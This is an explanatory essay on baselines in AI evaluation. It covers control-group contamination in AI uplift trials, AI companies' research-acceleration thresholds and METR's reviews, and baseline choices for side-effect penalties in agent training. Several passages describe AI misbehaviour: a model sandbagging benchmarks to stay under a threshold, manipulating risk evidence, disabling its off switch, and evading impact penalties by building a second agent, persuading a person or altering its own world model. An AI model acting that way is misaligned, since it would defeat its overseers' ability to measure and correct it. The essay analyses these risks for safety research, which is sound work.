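Contamination also shrinks a measured slowdown. Becker and colleagues checked 54 screen recordings of tasks on which developers weren't supposed to use AI, and found that they had used it in three of them, at least once apparently by accident. If this rate held throughout the trial and those tasks took as long as the AI group's, the true slowdown would be about 20% instead of the measured 19%. The developers knew they were being recorded, which probably discouraged cheating. But they could still use search engines, some of which use AI, so the baseline was not completely free of AI.

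### A biology trial with strict controls

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, went much further to keep AI away from the control group. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks in a real laboratory. Together, the tasks model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the researchers used harmless materials.

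Random assignment gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Before the assignment, everyone took a four-hour course on using language models so that both groups would start with similar skills.

The controls could use search engines, Wikipedia, YouTube, scientific databases and online textbooks. They could read forums and social media but not post on them, and they couldn't use email or messaging apps to ask for help. Firewalls blocked the websites of AI companies and the AI-written answers that search engines now show above their results. The researchers supplied laptops and phones, which participants used only during the sessions. The rules also banned studying for the tasks at home.

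To check compliance, the researchers tracked participants' computer use with monitoring software and asked the controls at the end whether they had used AI during the study. Of the 76 controls, 65 said never, two said once, two said occasionally, and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four who reported using AI did not change the trial's conclusions.

The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks. In the AI group, 5.2% did so, compared with 6.6% of the controls, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference, which just missed statistical significance, was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the controls succeeded. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible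 range is 0.74 to 2.62.

Contamination is unlikely to explain why the uplift was so small. For the cell task, the measured uplift was 13.6 points. If the four controls who admitted using AI did as well as the AI group, the formula gives a true uplift of 14.4 points. Counting the seven who gave no answer as AI users too raises it only to 15.9. Some controls may have lied because the rules forbade using AI, but many would have had to lie to hide a large effect.

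A bigger problem was that so few people completed the central tasks. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to do so. At the low success rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore weak evidence that AI gives no uplift, though Hong and colleagues think it probably rules out an average increase of more than 2.6 times for the models and novices they studied. They warn against treating this as a worst case, because better models and more skilled users could achieve more.

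### Should controls see AI search results?

Hong and colleagues blocked AI search answers, which gave them something close to a baseline without modern AI. But many people now see these answers whenever they search. To measure what a new model adds to the tools people already have, researchers should let the control group see these answers too, because blocking them would make the model's contribution look too large.

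The same search result can therefore contaminate one study and be part of the intended baseline in another. Researchers have to decide what they are asking before they set the rules, and their choices vary.

| Study | What the controls could use | How researchers checked | AI use by controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Search engines, including those that use AI, but no other generative AI | Screen recordings | In 3 of 54 recordings |
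| Hong and colleagues | The internet, with AI tools and AI search answers blocked | Firewalls, monitoring software and a final survey | 4 of 76 admitted it, and 7 gave no answer |
| Zhang and colleagues | The internet, with instructions to avoid AI search answers | Records of model use on the study's own platform | Unknown outside the platform |

Zhang and colleagues told their control group to avoid Google's AI answers by switching to the "Web" tab. They acknowledge that participants might have used AI elsewhere, but most of those who did the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were staff who worked on site for hourly pay, with no bonus for good results.

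That study found a much larger effect than the laboratory trial. On written and coding tasks about biology, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls. If the control group was contaminated, the true effect would be even larger. For example, if 10% of the controls did as well as the AI group, the true ratio would be about 6.4, because 6.4 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 6.4) is about 4.16. The formula for uplift in percentage points doesn't apply directly to ratios, and a little contamination can distort a large ratio considerably.

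The difference between the two studies probably has more to do with their tasks. A model can answer a written question almost entirely by itself, but it can't handle cells for a novice in a laboratory. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups named YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

### Human baselines for judging models

Evaluators also recruit experts to take a test so that they can compare a model's score with theirs. These human baselines have the same problem if the experts use AI. Suppose experts score 40% on their own and the model scores 70%. If 30% of the experts copy the model's answers (q = 30% in the same formula), the experts' average rises to 49%, and the model's lead falls from 30 points to 21.

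If the experts who set the baseline use the model being tested, their score includes some of the model's ability. This makes the model look less capable compared with people, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that it hasn't passed expert level.

Zhang and colleagues used expert baselines on four of their eight question sets. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Novices with AI scored higher than these experts on three of the four sets. If any experts broke the rule and scored higher as a result, the novices' advantage over unaided experts would be larger than the study reports.

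It is unclear how often people recruited for human baselines use AI. The two trials monitored their participants closely, so their rates may underestimate AI use among experts who work remotely. Evaluators can reuse human scores from before capable models existed, but only for tests that already existed then.

### Controls who have lost practice

A control group can also change when everyone follows the rules. Becker and colleagues point out that developers who work with AI a lot may become worse at working without it. A later trial would then find a larger speed-up partly because the control group had become slower.

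For example, suppose a developer needs 10 hours for a task alone and 8 with AI, a saving of 20%. After a year of relying on AI, the developer needs 12 hours alone and still needs 8 with AI. The measured saving is now 33%, though the developer works no faster with AI than before. Lost practice therefore exaggerates what AI adds to people's original abilities, whereas selection and contamination tend to hide uplift. The larger figure does correctly reflect the slowdown the developer would now face if the AI became unavailable.

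People may also retain what they learned from AI after they lose access to it, which would strengthen the control group and reduce the measured uplift. Hong and colleagues found that previous experience with language models did not significantly change the effect of AI on the cell task. But they compared people within one trial, which doesn't show whether novices in general now know more than they did before these models existed.

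There is little evidence on lost practice among developers either. In METR's first trial, AI appeared to save about 25% of the time for the only developer then known to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, the study's main AI coding tool. Becker and colleagues could not tell whether this developer had become better with AI or worse without it. A second developer later reported having had over 100 hours, and including that developer's tasks reduced the apparent saving to roughly zero.

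## Can AI-driven research speed-up be measured against a past rate?

AI companies use their own models for AI research, and their safety policies set thresholds for how much this may speed up the research. If progress became much faster, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone had prepared safeguards. A company can't measure the speed-up with a control group, because that would require a second copy of the company that works without AI, so it compares its current rate of progress with a past rate.

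The past rate of research is an endogenous baseline if AI had already sped up research during the years the company uses for comparison. The later speed-up then looks smaller than it is.

### What the three companies compare

| Company | Speed-up that meets the threshold | Past rate | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the rate | The rate it would expect, and the fastest it has seen, without significant AI help | Monitor AI development much more closely and publish Risk Reports with outside review |
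| OpenAI (Critical) | Five times the rate, for several months | 2024 | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google | "Substantially" faster | "Historical rates", with no dates | Protect the model's weights more strongly |

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers it met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has three conditions:

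- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect and the fastest extended rate it has observed without significant AI contributions to research. "Extended" means over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that the doubling comes substantially from automating research or engineering, and not from more staff, more compute or general productivity.
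- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to accelerate even more.

Since progress must be double both rates, the higher one decides the result. If r is the current rate, the first condition is

r ≥ 2 × max(expected rate without AI, fastest observed rate without AI)

OpenAI measures the time between model generations. A model reaches the company's Critical threshold if it brings about an improvement as large as the one between its earlier models o1 and o3 in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such progress took about 20 weeks in 2024. A "superhuman research-scientist agent" would also reach Critical, whatever the rate of progress. The lower threshold, High, also uses a 2024 baseline. It requires an effect equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

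One Google threshold requires that people have used the model to accelerate AI development and that this has substantially sped up progress. Google may judge this partly from its own record of accelerating research, because it doesn't expect other groups to put much more effort into such research than it does. A higher threshold doesn't use a past rate of progress. A model reaches it by fully automating the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

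### Why doubling the rate turns 9 into 81

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would bring in two. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, so the "effective scaleup" is 3 × 3 = 9. Over two such years, it is 9 × 9 = 81. To double the rate, a company therefore has to achieve an 81-fold gain in one year, not 18-fold.

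AI may speed up only part of this progress. If compute still triples each year and AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, the yearly gain is 3 × 9 = 27, or one and a half years' worth of baseline progress. To reach 81, or two years' worth, without faster compute growth, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year.

Doubling researchers' productivity is usually easier than doubling the rate of progress. Researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish, so Anthropic warns that doubling the inputs doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

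When METR investigated Anthropic this autumn, it found a large difference between the increase in staff productivity and the increase in the rate of progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Over roughly the same period, the company's benchmark scores rose only 1.9 times as fast as before. METR's developer studies showed that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. But even if the staff overestimated their productivity threefold, their productivity would have quadrupled while the rate of progress less than doubled.

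Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on its policy page that readers could have understood version 3.0 of its policy, from February, as referring to researchers' productivity. Version 3.1, from April, specified that it meant the rate of progress.

### Which past years count

Anthropic originally used a fixed baseline. Its March 2025 policy took the average rate of progress from early 2018 to early 2024, which it estimated at about 35-fold a year. That figure is the product of 4.2 from compute, 2.8 from better algorithms and an informal estimate of 3 from improvements made after a model's initial training. Two years' progress in one would therefore be roughly a 1,000-fold gain. Version 3.0 of the policy still referred to progress from 2018 to 2024, but version 3.4 gives no dates.

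The choice of baseline years can determine whether a company ever reaches its threshold. Suppose progress starts at 10 points a year on some capability index, and the rate grows by 30% every year. The table compares each year's rate with the fixed starting rate and with a rolling baseline, the average rate over the previous two years.

| Year | Points gained that year | Compared with year 0 | Compared with the previous two years |
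|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 | – |
| 2 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 22.0 | 2.2 | 1.47 |
| 6 | 48.3 | 4.8 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 137.9 | 13.8 | 1.47 |

Progress passes twice the fixed baseline in year 3. Against the rolling baseline, the ratio stays at 1.47 forever, even when progress is almost 14 times as fast as at the start. If the rate multiplies by g each year, the rolling ratio is

2g² / (g + 1)

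This reaches 2 only when g is about 1.62, so progress would have to accelerate by about 62% every year to trigger the rule. Slower acceleration would never trigger it, however long it lasted.

OpenAI's 2024 baseline is fixed. Google's "historical rates" could mean a fixed baseline or a moving one. A company that always used the last two years as its baseline would have the problem shown in the table.

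Anthropic's current baseline can rise, but only during periods without significant AI contributions. This should keep it from rising with an acceleration caused by AI. But Anthropic has to decide when AI's contributions became significant. Suppose progress ran at 10 points a year through 2024, 15 in 2025 and 28 now. If people alone achieved the 2025 rate over enough model generations, 15 becomes the baseline, and the current rate is about 1.9 times the baseline. If AI contributed significantly in 2025, the baseline stays at 10, and the current rate is 2.8 times the baseline.

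In its August Risk Report, Anthropic had to judge what caused the 2025 speed-up. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article (Zinner, 2026), reports that the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused it, but believed that its models had been "a key factor" in the faster trend continuing. Anthropic is right to use a faster baseline if those other factors did cause the speed-up, but if it underestimates AI's part in 2025, AI has raised the baseline used to judge AI's later effects.

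A fixed baseline from long ago can instead cause a false alarm about automated research, because a company could double its old rate just by spending far more on compute.

In July, Anthropic also decided how to treat cases where AI only prevents a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen from 10 points a year to 4 as easy improvements ran out, but AI keeps it at 10. Progress is then two and a half times as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic wouldn't consider the threshold crossed, because the slowdown from other causes might keep offsetting AI's help. The threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build the next one faster. Anthropic's choice is reasonable for that purpose, but a company could depend heavily on AI for its research without reaching the threshold.

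### Separating AI from compute and staff

Even a clear doubling in a company's rate of progress wouldn't show that AI caused it. A company that gives its researchers better models may also buy more compute and hire more people. If its yearly gain rises from 10 points to 20 while all three increase, AI could account for 8 of the extra points or for 2, and the trend would look the same. A randomised trial would avoid this problem, but this comparison involves a single company, which can't repeat 2026 without AI.

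METR had internal data and interviews as well as the trend. The Indian Express reports that METR was confident the acceleration did not come from training compute growing faster than before. Compute that grows at a steady rate adds to progress in both periods, so it can't explain why progress was faster in the later period. Other causes are still possible, such as more staff, more compute for experiments, or good ideas that people would have had without AI. METR concluded that AI caused most of the acceleration and that its share was growing.

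"Most" still leaves a wide range. If AI caused 60% of an increase in the rate of progress from 1 to 1.9, the rate without AI would have been 1.36, and AI would have multiplied it by only 1.4. If AI caused the whole increase, it would have multiplied the rate by 1.9. Anthropic's policy requires the doubling to be "substantially" attributable to automation but gives no minimum share.

AI may also have contributed to progress during the baseline period. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's account of METR's findings, gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025, when many programmers already used AI tools. If AI had made progress 10% faster in those months, the current rate would be 1.9 × 1.1 = 2.09 times the unaided rate. A contribution too small for Anthropic to call significant could therefore determine whether the current rate meets the threshold.

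### How Anthropic's verdict changed in 2026

In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its research threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The next major judgment, in April, concerned Claude Mythos Preview. *Overview*, an online summary of that model's system card, reports that the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had become 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep. The figure depended on where the analysts placed the break between the old and new trends. Most of that range is above 2, so Anthropic could not have ruled out reaching the threshold based on the rate alone. It attributed the acceleration to advances made by human researchers.

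Anthropic held this judgment with less confidence than for any earlier model. According to a passage of the system card quoted in a Hacker News discussion started by andsoitis, the main reason for the judgment was that, in the company's daily experience, the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers. That is good evidence about whether the model can replace researchers, but the rate of progress could double long before a model can replace all of them. In September, Anthropic similarly called the risk from Claude Mythos 5.1 low because the model remained well below the ability of the company's researchers and engineers.

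By August, the company's estimate was very close to the threshold. In the public Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

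A difference of 0.03 is far too small to settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

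METR's later estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes 2. The estimate also depends on which models METR counts. According to thezvi, an earlier Anthropic system card gave about 1.7, and adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate to about 1.9. Evaluators who count unreleased models only in the recent period will exaggerate the acceleration, because those models' scores appear before public release and older models' scores do not.

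On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Zinner explains that Anthropic based this determination on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. A day earlier, it had said in a system card that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, the two statements are compatible, because the system card covers only Mythos 5.2, while the filing concerns later models.

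A company that acts on expected progress can act earlier than one that waits for benchmark scores, which show an acceleration only after the research behind it has finished. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the filing doesn't specify which models the company expects, how fast it thinks progress will become, or when.

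Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers accelerate too. This is a serious reason for secrecy, but the secrecy means that the public has to trust METR's judgment about both the rate and its cause.

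### Is OpenAI's threshold too late?

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online post, argues that five times the 2024 rate is too high a threshold. If "several months" means six, OpenAI could make as much progress before it had to stop as would take two and a half years at the 2024 rate. The post rounds this up to about three years, and its author expects progress to be accelerating well beyond five times the 2024 rate by then.

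OpenAI partly anticipates this objection in its framework. The High threshold is supposed to come first and give the company time to invest in safety and security before a model reaches Critical. But for self-improvement, High requires only stronger security controls, whereas Critical requires OpenAI to halt development.

A higher multiple is also easier to confirm. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves open whether Anthropic's progress has doubled, but it excludes a fivefold increase. OpenAI's threshold is therefore less likely to trigger a false alarm. Anthropic's threshold gives a much earlier warning, but reaching it doesn't commit the company to stopping.

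The post's stronger objection is that nobody could tell when OpenAI had crossed the threshold. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to recognise equivalent progress between different models, or specify how many months "several" means. The past rate is also uncertain. The post cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that training algorithms double in efficiency every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95% confidence interval). If efficiency now doubled every two months, progress would be 2.3 times as fast as the short end of that interval implies and 7.2 times as fast as the long end implies. Whether this met a fivefold threshold would depend on the true past rate.

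OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. According to the post, self-improvement was the only tracked danger in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside group evaluated, while several tested the model's abilities in biology and hacking. In November, OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group may review its safety decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. These checks are internal, so they don't meet the demand for an independent verdict.

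The post proposes halting development when a model reaches a two-month time horizon, with an independent body judging whether it has. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that the model can complete half the time. This is a level of ability, so measuring it doesn't require a past rate. However, METR said in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

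OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* has since recommended basing shared thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. This would avoid comparisons with 2024, but it wouldn't solve the problem of self-certification. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's published values come from internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

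### When models produce the evidence

A model that writes better training code changes the real rate of progress, and an accurate measurement should show this. But a model that grades research tasks or analyses test results can change the *measured* rate without changing the real one. Companies now use models for both kinds of work.

In September, Anthropic published an automation index, which estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. This figure appears in a critic's list of complaints about the company in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic disclosed that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

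The index doesn't depend on a past rate of progress, but it doesn't measure speed. If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The total amount of work can also change. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 equally weighted tasks, and the company then adds 50 minor tasks, all led by Claude, because AI labour is cheap. Claude's share rises to 51%, though people still lead the same 74 tasks.

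The ratings could be wrong without any deception. If Claude led 15% of the work, model graders that wrongly credited it with leading 13% of the rest would also report 26%. But a constant error rate of 13% can't explain the whole increase, because the same graders would have reported at least 13% in February. The rise is probably real unless the graders, or the kinds of work they assessed, also changed. Anthropic could test this by having people rate a random sample from both months.

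Deliberate manipulation would be harder to detect. Suppose the unaided rate is 10 points a year and new models really gain 20. If the latest model hid 3 points of its ability on the benchmarks, the measured speed-up would fall from 2.0 to 1.7, below Anthropic's threshold. There is no evidence that a model has done this or biased the automation index.

Anthropic's policy nevertheless warns that, at the threshold for automated research, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and be very capable of deception. It recommends that developers then consider carefully whether "much of the key evidence is suspect" because AI systems have manipulated it. Anthropic announced in November that it had met this threshold, so the warning now applies to its own measurements of progress.

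## Which baseline should a penalty for side effects use?

Researchers can rerun a small simulated world without the agent that acted in it, whereas no company can rerun 2026 without AI. Researchers use such worlds to train agents to finish a task without needless damage. For example, a robot might learn to carry a box across a room without breaking a vase. Nobody can list in advance everything an agent might damage, so the researchers penalise change in general. They must then choose a baseline to measure that change from.

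Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treat this as a choice that designers can make separately from the rest of the penalty. At each step t, an agent in state sₜ takes an action aₜ and receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, d is the distance between the new state and a baseline state s′, and β is the weight given to that distance. The agent learns by trial and error to maximize its total. It still breaks eggs to make an omelette, because the reward outweighs the penalty, but it walks around the vase when crossing a room, because the detour takes only a little more time.

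The paper compares three baselines. The bracketed number in the symbols is the step at which the agent stops acting in the imagined world.

- The starting-state baseline is s′ₜ = s₀, the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾, the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

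Only the stepwise baseline depends on the agent's behaviour. The starting state is fixed, and the inaction baseline changes over time in the same way whatever the agent does.

### A vase on a conveyor belt

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and should then leave it alone.

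A simplified version shows how the baselines differ. Suppose the agent has 20 steps, and the vase breaks at step 5 if nobody touches it. The agent lifts it off at step 1 and collects its 50 points. It can then leave the vase where it is, or put it back at step 2, and the vase then breaks at step 6. The penalty is 1 point for every step at which the vase is broken in the actual world and intact in the baseline world, or the reverse.

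| Baseline | Total if the agent leaves the vase off | Total if it puts the vase back |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 50 | 35 |
| Inaction | 34 | 49 |
| Stepwise inaction | 50 | 50 |

With the starting-state baseline, the vase is always intact in the comparison world, so the agent loses 15 points if it lets the vase break.

With the inaction baseline, the vase breaks at step 5 in the comparison world. An agent that saves it is penalized for the difference at each of the 16 remaining steps. If it puts the vase back, the two worlds differ for only one step, and it keeps the 50 points. Researchers call it offsetting when an agent undoes the effects of its own task to get closer to the baseline. The totals are 50 − 16β if the agent leaves the vase off and 50 − β if it puts the vase back, so offsetting scores higher for any positive β. If β is above 50, the agent scores highest by never touching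 the vase, which then breaks.

The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason either to put the vase back on the belt or to leave it off. Once the agent has lifted the vase off, doing nothing matches the baseline exactly. If it puts the vase back, the vase breaks a few steps later in the comparison world too, because by then that world also includes the agent's having put it on the belt.

### Stopping a customer from eating

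The starting-state baseline works for the vase only because the task is to prevent a change. In another test world, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent's task is to reach a certain square, which it can do equally fast with or without touching the dish. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent with this baseline may take the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. Researchers use the term "interference" for an agent stopping changes that it did not cause.

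Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in both worlds and scored them from 0 for the bad behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour. In the sushi world, with both of the paper's finer distance measures, agents scored 0 under the starting-state baseline and close to 1 under the inaction and stepwise baselines. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so using the starting-state baseline was worse than having no penalty.

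In the vase world, the researchers tried eight versions of the distance measure. With the inaction baseline, five led the agent to put the vase back, and a sixth sometimes did. With the other two baselines, all eight versions worked well.

For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that gave the best score, so a badly chosen β does not explain the failures. The successes are best cases, because a designer outside a simulation has no such score to tune against. The researchers also gave the agent a perfect simulator to work out what would happen if it did nothing.

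### Why the distance measure matters too

Two versions avoided offsetting even with the inaction baseline, because of how they measure distance. One of them uses relative reachability, the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

S is the set of all states, and R(x; s) is how easily the agent can get from x to s. In this version, R is 1 if the agent can reach s from x and 0 if it can't. Suppose there are 100 states, and an action leaves the agent able to reach 60 of the 90 states reachable from the baseline. If it gains no new ones, the distance is 0.3. An agent with an intact vase has lost no options compared with a world where the vase is broken, so it receives no penalty and has nothing to undo.

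However, this version ignores any damage that the agent could later reverse. In a different test, it led an agent with the inaction baseline to disable its off switch. Versions that counted gains as well as losses did not cause this, but they give the agent less freedom to make useful changes.

A simpler measure depends only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so the agent gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In a test where the agent had to push a box out of its way, this measure failed with all three baselines.

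### A baseline that the agent helped to create

The stepwise baseline is endogenous because it starts from the previous state, sₜ₋₁, which is partly the result of the agent's earlier actions. The forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. By the time the vase hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent receives no penalty for breaking it.

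The usual fix is to simulate forward. After each action, a program predicts how the world would develop from the actual state and from the baseline state if the agent did nothing more. In the predictions made just after the drop, the vase breaks in the first but not in the second, so the agent receives the penalty when it lets go.

An early version by Turner and colleagues compared the two predictions at a single later moment, so it missed anything that happened after that moment. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step, giving the difference k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the vase breaks two steps later, the penalty is 0.9², or 81%, of the penalty for breaking the vase immediately. If the vase breaks 20 steps later, the penalty is only 12% of that amount.

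Simulating forward makes the agent pay for damage when it sets the damage in motion, but gives it no reason to prevent that damage afterwards. In Vika's clearest example, an agent has to drive along a straight road:

1. The agent accelerates. If it does nothing more, the car will run a red light and hit a pedestrian, so it pays the penalty for this straight away.
2. From then on, the baseline is a world in which the car hits the pedestrian.
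3. Driving on costs nothing more. Braking might even bring a second penalty, because it departs from the baseline.

With the inaction baseline, the car never set off and the pedestrian is unharmed, so the agent has a reason to brake.

### When undoing an effect is the right thing to do

Braking at the light is a form of offsetting, because the agent undoes its own acceleration. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses a similar case, in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping and the wind could knock over a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline and forward simulation, the agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes the door behind it, as desired.

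An agent shouldn't undo a result that is the purpose of its task, such as the unbroken vase on the conveyor belt, but it should undo a change it made only to get the task done, such as opening the door. None of the three baselines makes this distinction. The inaction baseline encourages the agent to undo both kinds of change, and the stepwise baseline encourages it to undo neither.

Vika would keep the inaction baseline but change the reward so that the agent earns points for as long as the task stays done. In the simplified vase example, the agent might earn 2.5 points for each step the vase is off the belt, instead of 50 points at once. Leaving the vase off would still be worth 34 points (50 − 16), but putting it back after one step would be worth only 1.5 (2.5 − 1).

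Lindner and colleagues have three objections to this approach. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage. Many tasks have no clear end. And an agent that keeps earning points after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. They prefer a baseline built from a map of causes and effects, which would let the agent undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. This baseline also requires a clear goal, and they leave tasks without one as an open problem.

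### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is harmless. Lindner and colleagues point out that this is reasonable for a cleaning robot but not for an agent driving on a motorway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. The stepwise baseline has this problem throughout the drive, and the inaction baseline also has it if the agent takes over from a human while the car is moving.

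When the default outcome is dangerous, comparing the agent against it can hide other harm. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where the baseline is always a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also spill in the crash. Following the road would be a better default, but someone would have to define such a default separately for each kind of task. Krakovna replies to a reader that the baseline is meant to be what happens by default, not what *should* happen. It is there to avoid blaming the agent for changes it didn't cause. It can do this even when the default is terrible, but the agent's distance from the baseline is then a poor measure of safety.

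Lindner and colleagues also describe a problem in worlds where small causes have large effects. If just moving around eventually changes the weather, every action leads to a world very different from one in which the agent did nothing. The agent then never acts if the penalty weight β is high, and may cause real harm if it is low. They suggest comparing the *probability* of each outcome with and without the agent's actions, since many small disturbances would change the weather anyway.

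### Escaping the penalty

Stuart Armstrong has argued that a capable agent could escape the penalty by building a second agent. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, summarise the argument in their review of the field. It concerns penalties that measure distance by what the agent itself is able to achieve. With the stepwise baseline, it goes as follows:

1. The first agent builds a second one and programs it to do nothing at first. This leaves the first agent's own abilities unchanged, so it pays no penalty.
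2. The first agent then does nothing, permanently. Its actual world and its baseline world are now identical at every step, so the penalty stays at zero.
3. The second agent starts work. Whatever it does happens in both worlds, so none of it counts.

Forward simulation makes this harder because the predictions would include the second agent's later actions. But the second agent could be set to preserve the first agent's abilities only while the first behaves as the simulation assumes. If the first agent does nothing, both in the simulation and in reality, the second agent can't tell the two apart and has to keep some limits.

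The inaction baseline is harder to evade by building a second agent, because that agent doesn't exist in a world where the first never acted. A penalty on changes to the world therefore counts the second agent's effects. If the penalty measures only the first agent's abilities, whether a second agent can get around it depends on which changes it penalises. Naiff and Goel report that a second agent can get around a rule against gaining ability, but not one against losing it. They add that the first agent might not need to build anything, since it could persuade a person to act for it.

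This is a theoretical argument about an agent that can plan and build, not an experimental result. But the gap in the stepwise penalty is real, because the penalty ignores anything the agent has already set running if creating it incurred no penalty.

Naiff and Goel also describe a more direct way for an agent to move the baseline. Outside a simulation, the agent would have to use its own model of the world to predict what would have happened without its actions. If it could alter that model, it could make the baseline match the outcome of any action it chose. Naiff and Goel found little research on this problem.

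### Comparing value instead of distance

All of these penalties treat change as bad, even when it is an improvement. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, also compare the agent's world with a world without it, but ask how good each world is. Their baseline value is

V∅ = E[r*(H∅)]

H∅ is the future if nobody deploys the agent, r* is the total value of that future according to the designer's real preferences, and E is the average over everything the designer is unsure about. An agent is beneficial if its expected value V is above V∅, the expected value of not deploying it, however much the agent changes the world. An agent that saves a vase from the belt therefore scores well, whereas a penalty with the inaction baseline might count the rescue against it.

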